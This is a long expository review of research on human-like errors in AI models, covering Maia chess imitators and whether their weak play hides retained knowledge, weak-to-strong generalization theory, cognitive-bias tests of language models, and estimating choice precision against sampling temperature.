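McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to reproduce players' mistakes instead of removing them by denoising, so they built a family of chess models called Maia to predict what a person of a given strength would play. They trained one model for each of nine 100-point rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, using 12 million games between players in that band. They tested the models on separate games, leaving out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

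The Maia models predicted the human move 46% to 53% of the time, depending on the model and the players' strength. Stockfish predicted it 33% to 41% of the time. The best version of Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, predicted it 46% of the time. Both Maia and Leela were less accurate on worse moves, but Maia kept its advantage, and nearly every Maia model predicted large mistakes better than any version of Leela.

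McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that weakening a strong program does not make it play like a weak human. Websites commonly weaken programs by limiting how many moves ahead they search, which directly bounds their rationality. Yet every weakened version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest-searching version they tested best predicted the moves of almost everyone, including fairly weak players. A program that cannot look far ahead makes different mistakes from people, and apparently has to learn from them to blunder as they do.

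Even Maia plays better than the players it was trained on if it always chooses the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues report that the Maia model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500, an observation that prompted their own research. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results hint at the same effect, since their models were usually best at predicting players in the band just above the one they had learned from. The most common move among 1300-rated players seems more typical of a 1400-rated player.

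*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input along with the position. It predicted 53.3% of human moves on average, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia model. No model could get near 100%, because players differ and each player's choices are noisy. Maia-2's perplexity was 4.07, so its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely moves.

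Maia-2 also predicted bad moves less well than good ones. Tang and colleagues explain that bad moves are more random than good ones, which are often obvious. But blunders cannot be entirely random. Maia-2 gave the moves people played a higher probability than the Maia model for 1900-rated players did, and its advantage was greatest on blunders and other errors. Better data and information about the players' ratings could hardly have helped so much if blunders were spread evenly over all the bad moves available.

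There is more direct evidence that weak players share some blunders. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports over a million positions in the Lichess database where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting but the best move at higher settings. A blunder here is a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In each position, the blunder is Maia-2's most likely move for a weak player, so lowering the temperature at that setting would make it more certain. These are the model's estimates, not counts of human moves, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. Still, Maia-2 is the most accurate predictor of human moves in these comparisons, and its estimates suggest that weak players make many of the same blunders.

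### Does a model that plays badly lack the knowledge to play well?

An imitator could make a beginner's blunder because it has not detected the threat to its queen, or because it has detected the threat and predicts that a beginner would miss it. In the second case, it resembles the actress in Yudkowsky's comparison. Jiao and colleagues tried to distinguish the two cases using Maia-2. They kept the position and the model's parameters fixed and changed only the rating setting, so any difference in play had to come from that setting.

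Jiao and colleagues first checked what information the model carried at each setting. As Maia-2 processes a position, it produces an internal state of 1,024 numbers. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from this state whether each of 172 chess concepts was present, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The concepts included whether a given piece has more attackers than defenders, whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, and whether a player can capture the opposing queen.

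The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the beginner and expert settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others, with accuracy of about 93% even in the hardest case, when Jiao and colleagues applied expert-setting probes to beginner-setting states. So when Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will leave a piece undefended, its internal state nearly always still encodes that the piece is under attack.

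They then tried to recover the better moves. Maia-2's last layer, which contains about 8% of the model's parameters, turns the internal state into a probability for each move. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained a separate copy of this layer to choose the best move and left the rest of the model unchanged. In a separate test without retraining, they amplified the internal features most closely associated with the concept and, as a control, amplified randomly chosen features. The table gives the percentage of new positions in which the model chose the best move.

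| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining can teach a model new things as well as bring out what is already there, but Jiao and colleagues have good reasons for thinking that it mostly did the latter in raising accuracy from 14.4% to 82.8%. The moves they used as correct answers were ones that Maia-2 already predicted at its highest setting. The last layer is also linear, so it can only reweight information in the internal state. The strongest evidence is that accuracy below 1200 still rose to 80.0% when they retrained the layer only on states from the highest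 setting. The layer could then find the right move in beginner-setting states, which it had not seen in retraining.

Their other control is more ambiguous. They tested each retrained layer on positions involving different concepts. At ratings of 1200 and above, it did worse on average than the original. This shows that the retraining had not simply produced a stronger player, but the same result would be expected if each layer had learned a narrow habit, such as moving whichever piece is under attack on a certain square. Jiao and colleagues had selected test positions in which the best move dealt with the concept in question, so such a habit would score very well on them. In a real game the model isn't told which concept matters, so the 82.8% is weak evidence of how well the retrained model would play at the beginner setting.

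The feature test is less open to this objection because it does not retrain the connection between the internal state and the moves. The researchers did use other positions to tune how strongly to amplify the features, but tuning random features in the same way achieved almost nothing. The gain to 42.7% is therefore better evidence that the model had the relevant information and was not using it. The study makes a convincing case that Maia-2 retains the information at low settings. It is less certain how much of the ability to turn it into good moves the model also retains, and the retraining probably supplied some of that ability.

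The finding also covers only simple facts about the current board. Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 in 2024 and found that two of the 172 concepts, whether a player has both bishops and whether a player can capture the queen, were equally easy to read from its internal state at every rating setting. But the internal state reflected Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at high settings than at low ones. At low settings, the model may thus still represent which pieces are under attack but represent less accurately who is winning. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test planning several moves ahead or long-term judgement.

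The study also included only positions in which Maia-2 finds the best move at a high skill setting, so the model's ability to find it was guaranteed from the start. If players at every level fall into the same trap, the model may predict the blunder at every setting, and the study does not show whether the model has the knowledge to avoid it.

### Strong models that learn from weak ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) took a strong model that had already learned from a large body of text and trained it further on answers from a weaker model instead of from people, mistakes included. If the strong model had only imitated its teacher, it would have performed no better than the teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of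 the performance gap between them. For instance, if the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could score 90%, a score of 75% would recover half the gap.

Unlike ChessFormer, the student here has only one teacher, so it isn't taking a vote among people who err in different places. It must be treating some of the teacher's errors differently from the rest of the teacher's answers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of how this can happen for a simple class of learners. In its most basic form, the teacher's mean squared error has two parts. One part, I, follows patterns that the student is able to represent. The other part, F, does not. Then

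teacher's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

where A is the error the student would make even if it learned from perfect answers. The student inherits I in full and filters out F. It beats its teacher when F is larger than A.

Suppose a student learns to value houses from an estate agent's figures. The agent overvalues houses with even street numbers by £20,000 and undervalues those with odd numbers by the same amount. He also overvalues houses with gardens by £10,000 and undervalues those without by the same amount. Half the houses have gardens, half have even numbers, and the two are unrelated. The student knows which houses have gardens but not their street numbers, so the street-number errors average out and it learns only the error about gardens. It will typically be wrong by £10,000. If another agent makes the £20,000 error about gardens and the £10,000 error about street numbers,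 he is as accurate as the first, but his student will typically be wrong by £20,000.

Li and Cai give a similar mathematical example with two cases. The teachers' average squared error is 5 in both, while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A student can therefore do worse than its teacher, and the teacher's accuracy alone does not predict whether it will.

Li and Cai also prove that comparing several teachers' answers reveals where the teachers differ but cannot reveal an error they all make. Three thermometers that agree may all be two degrees too high, and more readings from them will not show whether they are. They have to be checked against a known temperature. Even unlimited examples without correct answers cannot, in general, close the gap left by the teachers' shared errors. A limited number of checked answers can narrow it, and the number needed does not grow with the size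 of the student's internal representation.

It is unclear how well this describes large language models. Li and Cai's proofs cover linear learners. A large language model can represent very complicated patterns, probably including most of its weaker teacher's mistakes, so something else must stop it from copying them all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes three explanations from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper itself analyses a case in which none of these applies. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) points out that much of the theory is abstract and does not guarantee that ordinary training methods would produce the effect.

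The theories broadly agree that a student gains by disagreeing with its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that the expected difference between the student's and teacher's errors depends on how far their predictions diverge. Their analysis also suggests that the student does better when it concentrates its probability on fewer answers, much as a chess imitator does better at a low temperature. In their experiments, the student consistently improved when they added reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of teacher and student in the usual loss, to the training.

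Systematic errors are harder to deal with. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) observes that earlier studies generally assume clean data, whereas weak teachers and their data often share misleading patterns. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows a field, a weak teacher may label any animal in a field as a cow, and the student's training photographs will contain few counterexamples. The paper proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could help where earlier training has already made the student confident in the right answers, but it would presumably reinforce any errors the student is confident in.

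In all these experiments, the weak teacher is an imperfect substitute for a person. GPT-2 makes the mistakes of a small model, which need not resemble those of a doctor or a lawyer. A strong model may also reproduce human mistakes more easily than GPT-2's, because the millions of human documents in its training data contain so many of them. The experiments show that a model trained on flawed answers doesn't necessarily copy every flaw, but they don't show which human flaws it would leave out.

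### From games and invented facts to ordinary text

Zhang and colleagues tried once to extend their chess result to language. They asked several existing language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This fits the idea that sharpening removes noise. But nobody knows how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have answered the same questions, so the test cannot show that the models surpassed them. The answers were also in the passages, so the test measured reading rather than what the models had absorbed from writers' beliefs.

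Chess players' errors are probably more independent than writers'. Apart from memorised openings, a player usually has to find a move alone, in a position that nobody has seen before. Writers read one another, so a false claim about a historical figure can pass from a newspaper into a book and then onto hundreds of web pages. Training a model on those pages treats each copy as a separate demonstration. In the experiment with 100 simulated experts, 21 people with the same false belief would have been enough to outvote the 20 who knew the truth. In ordinary text, one mistaken source and 20 writers who copied it would have the same effect.

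Other differences could make text more favourable than chess. Lichess players have only seconds or minutes for a move, and they lack the tools and hindsight that writers have. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately removed every strong player from their data, while a language model's training text includes textbooks and reference works. A model that learned from both good and bad writers could do better than ChessFormer simply by writing like the good ones.

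Maia-2 can adjust its mistakes to suit the person it imitates, but it receives that person's rating as a number. A language model has to infer a writer's competence from spelling, tone and the quality of the preceding text. Jiao and colleagues warn that their study does not show that language models use the same mechanism as Maia-2. They add that telling a language model to write like a novice does not guarantee that it will make a novice's mistakes. Checking this would require independent measures of what novices know, which for most subjects are much harder to obtain than chess ratings.

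Researchers can also check a model's answers in chess and on invented facts. Stockfish can grade any move, and Abreu and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves. Much writing has no such key, for example for whether an essay weighs its evidence fairly or a letter gives good advice. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results show the removal of errors, and are not evidence that a model can find new solutions that a human expert could not.

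## Psychology tests of bias in language models

Many judgements cannot be checked against a correct answer. For decades, psychologists have detected some biases in such judgements by comparing people's answers to two questions that differ only in something that should not matter. Since about 2022, researchers have asked language models the same kinds of question to see whether the models make the same systematic errors as people.

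### How the tests work

Some of the tests have a correct answer. In the hospital problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used in 1974, a larger hospital has about 45 births a day and a smaller one about 15. Which hospital has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are boys? The answer is the smaller one, because small samples stray further from 50%, but many people say there is no difference.

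Other tests use matched prompts. A control prompt describes a decision, and a treatment prompt describes the same decision with something added that tends to mislead people. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 tests for 30 biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 of their items and scored each one as follows:

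s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, and μ_C and μ_T are the average option numbers the model chose in the control and treatment versions. The largest possible shift is n − 1, so the score lies between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 if the addition pushes people towards higher-numbered options and −1 if it pushes them towards lower ones, so a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's.

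Anchoring, for example, is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. Suppose a model must estimate what share of a firm's customers will renew their contracts, using eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt first asks whether the share is more or less than 90%. In ten control answers, the model picks 40% eight times and 50% twice. These are options 5 and 6, so the average option number is 5.2. In ten treatment answers, it picks 60% eight times and 50% twice, for an average of 6.8. The score is (6.8 − 5.2) / 10 = 0.16, and the average estimate rises from 42% to 58%.

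The repetition helps to separate bias from noise, since two single answers could easily differ by chance. The score also depends on the added number being irrelevant, which is clear enough when the number comes from a wheel of fortune. But in ordinary conversation, a number that someone mentions often carries information, so a model that shifts its estimate a little is not necessarily reasoning badly.

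### Early results, and errors that faded

The first studies found human-like errors. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic psychology tasks to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It made several of the mistakes people make, but matched or outperformed them on some tasks. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that models, like people, reasoned better about believable situations than about unrealistic or abstract ones. For example, people who hear that all flowers need water and that roses need water often accept the conclusion that roses are flowers, which is true but does not follow from the premises.

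Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues then tested a series of OpenAI models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. Larger ones gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct. So the human error appeared only at an intermediate level of ability, presumably because a model has to understand the question fairly well before it can make this error.

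Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give that account of the results in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which also reports their own tests. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, twelve tasks each, and ran every task ten times. They counted an error as human-like only if it matched the bias the task was designed to reveal. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors in 21.7% of its answers, more than any other model, but made other errors in 44%. For GPT-4 the figures were 4.2% and 15%.

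Many of the other errors were ones that hardly any person would make. When asked which of four letters someone must turn over to check a postage rule, Google's Bard correctly explained why two of them needed checking but then named only one. The same model could also solve a problem on one attempt and reason absurdly on the next. The models' wrong answers mostly did not cluster on common human mistakes, although we would expect them to if the models had simply absorbed people's biases.

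### Questions about beliefs and about preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put sixteen classic questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, and collected 100 answers per question from each model. Ten of the questions, such as the hospital problem, concern beliefs, and the laws of probability or the facts settle their answers. The other six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk.

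One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between an extra $500 for certain and an even chance of an extra $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 answers. Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both parts in all 100 answers.

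The largest models gave mostly human-like answers to about half or more of the preference questions, and mostly rational answers to at least half of the belief questions.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

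As models improved, they also answered the belief questions more rationally but the preference questions more like humans. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older model, answered only two belief questions rationally. Claude 2 gave the human answer to only one preference question, while its successor did so for four.

The evidence for beliefs is stronger than the evidence for preferences. Six questions is a small sample, and asking each one 100 times doesn't make up for that, because a model often gives the same answer every time. Bini and colleagues found that large models gave fewer rational answers to preference questions than smaller models of the same generation, a statistically significant difference, but the increase in human-like answers was not significant.

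Some of the six preference patterns, like loss aversion, may also be genuine preferences rather than mistakes. In every answer, all four large models chose to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour paid out. This pattern violates expected utility theory, but many thoughtful people choose the same way even when they know that it does.

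### Questions that models have already read

The classic questions appear in textbooks, lecture notes and websites, usually with the answer. A model that solves one may be repeating a published answer, in which case the test reveals little about how it would judge an unfamiliar problem.

There are clear signs that language models recognise well-known psychology tests. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Six of the seven models in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study named the problem in some of their answers, and GPT-4 named it in nine of ten. The study also included rewritten versions of three tasks, which people find easier than the originals. Only one of the rewrites was easier for the models, which generally did better on the famous wording. Binz and Schulz had also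 found that small changes of wording could ruin GPT-3's performance.

Bini and colleagues' results contain another example, though they do not discuss it as one. Three of their questions test whether the participant understands that larger samples are more reliable. GPT-4 got the hospital problem right every time, along with a question about the heights of army recruits. In the third question, an urn of 10 beads and an urn of 100 have the same mix of colours, and the participant must guess the majority colour after drawing either 9 beads from the small urn or 15 from the large one, replacing each bead before the next draw. The large urn is the better choice because it allows more draws, and the size of the urn is irrelevant. GPT-4 chose the small urn, as people tend to, in all 100 answers. This is only one question, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got it right, but GPT-4's grasp of the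 principle evidently depended on how the question was posed.

Training text could produce biased answers as well as hide them. Textbooks that discuss the hospital problem explain that most people get it wrong and give the right answer, while those that discuss the two gambles above report what most people chose, often without calling any choice correct. A model that reproduced both would give rational answers about beliefs and humanlike answers about preferences, which is what Bini and colleagues found. They conjecture instead that training on human feedback made the preferences more human, while more data and computation improved the beliefs. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

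New scenarios reduce the problem of models having seen the tests in training, but don't eliminate it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that Malberg and colleagues started from a chart of 188 known biases, ranked them by how often researchers cite them, and kept the top 30 that they could test. A model's training data may not include the particular business scenario used in a test, but it discusses these biases more than almost any others.

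Randomly generated data are a better safeguard against models reciting known answers. Bini and colleagues generated 600 series of numbers in which each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous one and adds a random shock. The models saw a chart of the first 40 values and forecast later ones. People in such experiments expect high values to persist longer than they do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the persistence about right when forecasting one step ahead, while smaller models overestimated it. Five steps ahead, the large models overestimated it too. Because the series were new, at least this human-like bias does not come from reciting a known answer. It could still come from a shortcut that any forecaster might use, such as assuming that later values will resemble the last one on the chart.

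### Anchoring persists, but other biases run backwards

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 27,500 prompts per model at each sampling temperature. According to Kraishan, the models responded in line with the bias in 18% to 57% of cases. These percentages are hard to interpret alone, because a model answering at random would also match the human bias some of the time.

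Kraishan's scores distinguish between models whose answers shift in the same direction as people's and models whose answers shift in the opposite direction. He tested seven models from four families on six biases, with five items per bias and ten runs per item, for 12,350 calls in all. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from late 2025. The table gives the average score for each bias, with the range of uncertainty across items.

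| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Drift towards a number just mentioned | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue a failing plan because they have already invested in it | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
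| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Availability | Judge events that come to mind easily as more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Kraishan found anchoring in all seven models, and it was the only bias in the human direction. On framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion, all seven showed the opposite of the human pattern. With only five items per bias, though, only the anchoring and framing results remained statistically significant after Kraishan corrected for testing six biases at once.

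Bini and colleagues asked models what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations after a wheel of fortune had landed on 10 or 65. (The original question was about the percentage of UN members that are African.) The number never swayed GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it swayed Claude 3 Opus in 57% of its answers and Llama 3 70B in all of them. These results need not conflict with Kraishan's anchoring result, because the UN question is famous and has a factual answer that a model can recall without using the anchor. Kraishan's items require estimates in business scenarios, which have no known answer to recall. Anchoring in people is also mainly a problem when they don't know the answer.

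The results on framing are similarly hard to explain. Three of Bini and colleagues' large models reproduced the human pattern perfectly in the two-part gamble, while Kraishan's models reversed it in business decisions. Either newer models behave differently, or models give the human response to the textbook gamble but not to other framing problems. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

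Kraishan hypothesises that training models towards the answers people prefer has made them overcorrect for bias. His interpretation of the loss aversion score is inconsistent. He argues that any shift between the two versions of an item is a response to something irrelevant, because both contain the same information that matters for the decision. But he also says that someone who simply maximised expected value would produce the negative score he found for loss aversion. If the two versions were equivalent, that person would score zero. The negative score, which is the largest "reversal" in the study, may therefore reflect sound decision-making.

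In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much bigger effects from the order of the options. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B at a temperature of zero. On survey questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. When the models compared two items, swapping the order changed GPT-4o-mini's choice in 30% of cases and Qwen's in 66%. By contrast, in 83% to 91% of cases where a question about people from different social groups gave too little information to answer, the models correctly replied that they could not tell. Order affects people's answers too, but Huang and colleagues attribute the models' preference for the first option to how developers train them, not to human text.

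They also looked for the biases inside the two open models, Llama and Qwen. Using probes like those in the Maia-2 study, they could tell from a model's internal state, with 97.8% accuracy, whether its prompt had encouraged or discouraged a biased shortcut. This is limited evidence of an internal bias, because one prompt stated that past examples are often reliable guides and the other that they are not, and any model that can process those sentences must represent the difference somewhere. Altering the internal state along the direction they had found gave better evidence, as it reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, when they used this method against judgement biases, Qwen's scores on other benchmarks fell by up to 19 percentage points.

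### Whether longer reasoning helps

One influential theory holds that people's biases come from fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can override. On that theory, reasoning models should show less bias. Kraishan tested this by comparing each reasoning model with a version that answers directly, and by asking for reasoning of up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

The reasoning models were no less biased. Their average absolute score was 0.031 higher, with an interval from −0.010 to +0.074. This difference is too small to interpret because random variation in answers also raises the absolute score. An unbiased model whose answers typically varied by one step on an eleven-option scale would average about 0.036. Bias did not shrink reliably in any model as it reasoned for longer.

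However, the models did not reason for long. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average when it could have used 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting. The limits had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which averaged between 1,300 and 1,650. The study is good evidence that switching on reasoning doesn't remove anchoring in an ordinary business question, but it can't rule out that much longer reasoning would.

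Asking the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five items. Kraishan recommends testing this as an easy remedy, but it reduced anchoring by about a tenth (0.015 from an average of 0.163), and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

Reasoning helps when there is something to calculate. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own payoff should defect. When told the game would last one round, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated, whereas GPT-4o cooperated 22% of the time. Models can't calculate the answer when the test for anchoring asks them to estimate, for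 example, what share of an imaginary firm's customers renew. This may be why anchoring has persisted while errors like the bat-and-ball one have become less common.

### The same error for a different reason

A model may make the same error as a person for a different reason. A person may anchor because she starts from the number she heard and adjusts too little. A model may anchor because its training text contains the judgements of people who anchored, because numbers in a document tend to resemble other numbers nearby, or because it uses the number as a hint. Any of these could produce a score of 0.16.

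A test that scores only a model's answer can count it as a human bias even when the model gives a different reason for it. Most people think that switching doors in the Monty Hall problem makes no difference, because they assume the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. In one of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's transcripts, the smallest Llama 2 model also concluded that switching made no difference, but the reason it gave was that the contestant would certainly lose by keeping the first door and certainly win by switching.

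The reasons models give for their answers are not fully reliable either. Kraishan cites experiments in which models' explanations left out the hints that had changed their answers. A firmer test is to change the conditions and see whether the model's errors change in the same way as people's.

Zheng and colleagues had language models play games from earlier experiments with people, using the same payoffs. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the instructions gave the probability that the game would continue after each round. When that probability was zero, the game lasted only one round. People cooperated 9% of the time with these instructions and 10% when told directly that there would be one round. The models cooperated 33% and 16% of the time, respectively.

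Zheng and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the human tendency to cooperate when an interaction may continue, but their figures suggest that this isn't true of every model. With a continuation probability of zero, Claude 3.5 cooperated every time, Claude 3.7 in 62.5% of rounds and GPT-4o in 31%. The other three cooperated 3% of the time or less, which is below the human rate. Only GPT-4o was close to the average of 33%. Wording that has no bearing on the incentives can still greatly change how often some models cooperate. Claude 3.5 cooperated in every round when the continuation probability was given as zero, but in only 37.5% when the prompt plainly announced a single round.

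Rock-paper-scissors shows rigidity more clearly. After losing a round, many models strongly tended to play the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, such as paper after losing to rock. Zheng and colleagues matched them against two simple programs that each followed a rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The first repeated its winning moves, so a model that had just lost to rock would usually meet rock again and win with paper. The second usually switched to scissors after winning with rock, so paper would usually lose. On average the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first program and 6.4 behind the second. People finished 2.0 wins ahead of the first and 6.4 ahead of the second, because they noticed that the second tended to repeat its losing moves and adapted.

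Other comparisons also suggest that the models may share some of people's errors, but that different circumstances cause or reduce them. Easier wordings of the classic problems help people but mostly did not help the models. In the forecasting task, explaining the formula behind the numbers made no difference to people but made the large models' forecasts more biased.

Describing a bias to a model to reduce it can have the opposite effect. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of the main findings about how people misjudge gambles, and told them to be rational investors and avoid these mistakes. Compared with only telling the models to be rational, this lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20. Because the models are trained to continue text, a page describing how people choose may make those choices more likely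 to come next.

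## Whether language models choose with human-like noise

Psychology tests measure how far a model's average answer shifts, and they repeat each question mainly to average out random variation. But people's choices also vary at random, and a model that imitated people closely would vary in the same way. To compare models with people, researchers fit the softmax rule to a model's choices and estimate β, the choice precision.

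### Estimating precision from repeated choices

Suppose a commuter chooses between a bicycle (utility 2) and a taxi (utility 1) on 100 mornings and cycles on 73 of them. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in utility, so

β = ln(73/27) / (2 − 1) ≈ 0.99

With more options, researchers look for the β that makes the recorded choices most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives the condition

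Σ P_β(i) u_i = average utility of the options actually chosen

where P_β(i) is the softmax probability of option i. For example, someone whose trips by bicycle, by taxi and on foot have an average utility of 1.58 gets a β of 1. If she takes the best option every time, no finite β satisfies the condition and the estimate goes to infinity. Helzner keeps it finite with a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. Other researchers simply set an upper limit.

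The condition depends only on the utilities the researcher wrote down. A commuter who cycles on all 73 dry mornings and takes a taxi on all 27 wet ones therefore gets a β of 0.99, although her choices are completely consistent.

### How the sampling temperature enters the estimate

A language model's output probabilities are proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is a token's logit. Suppose that the logits for a set of options are κ times their utilities, plus a constant. The choices then follow the softmax rule with

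β = κ/τ

The estimate therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of τ as well as on the model. If κ is 1, an experimenter can make the model match people with a β of 0.5 by setting τ to 2.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) acknowledge that this problem affects their estimates. They ran every model at τ = 1 and advise reading the estimates only as precision at that nominal setting. They say that separating a model's preferences from the effects of sampling would require access to its logits.

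With that access, a researcher could stop the model just before it answers and read its probabilities for "bicycle" and "taxi" before the temperature is applied. Probabilities of 73% and 27% would give κ ≈ 0.99 from a single query. If the answer is one token and the provider applies τ exactly as stated, multiplying the estimated β by τ gives the same κ.

Neither method works as well when the model reasons before it answers. The temperature then affects every token of the reasoning, and by the end the model may give one option almost all the probability. Most of the variation between attempts comes from the reasoning. A researcher could average the final probabilities over many attempts, but the average would still depend on the temperature used to generate the reasoning.

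### Does precision fall as the temperature rises?

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on a standard belief-updating problem. Someone picks one of two boxes of red and blue balls, with a known probability of picking each, and draws a ball. The model must say which box it came from. In one case, the left box has 100 red balls, the right box has 50 red and 50 blue, and the left box is picked with a probability of 20%. If the ball is red, the probability that it came from the left box is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so the better answer is the right box. The model briefly showed its calculations before answering. It answered each of 400 such problems 20 times at each temperature.

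With a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the estimated β was infinite at τ = 0, 13.25 at τ = 0.5 and 8.93 at τ = 1. Even 8.93 is high, since a model with that β chooses a box about 97% of the time when the box has a 60% chance of being the right one.

If β were κ/τ, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have raised it to about 17.9, but the estimates are too uncertain to test this. The appendix lists coefficients exactly twice as large, 26.49 (standard error 10.23) and 17.86 (standard error 5.44), probably because the log-odds in this problem rise by 2β for each unit of expected payoff. The difference between the two coefficients is smaller than its standard error, which is about 11.6 if the estimates are treated as independent.

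The fit could also make a bias look like noise. Huang and colleagues added the mirror image of every observation, with left and right exchanged, which forces the fitted curve to give each box a probability of 50% when the evidence is even. A model that favoured the left box would therefore appear less precise rather than biased. This is a concern because other models have strongly preferred whichever option comes first.

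Helzner's study covered more temperatures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose which insurance claims to investigate and, in a second task, chose among gambles on urns that paid between $0 and $3. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's precision fell as τ rose in both tasks, with a probability of at least 98% that the overall trend was downward. The table gives the estimates of its precision for the gambles and the values that κ/τ would predict from the estimate at τ = 1.

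| τ | Estimated β | 90% interval | Predicted by κ/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.4 | 74.4 to 167.2 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 106.9 | 72.6 to 163.8 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 99.5 | 65.4 to 154.6 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 84.0 | 57.1 to 126.1 | 84 |
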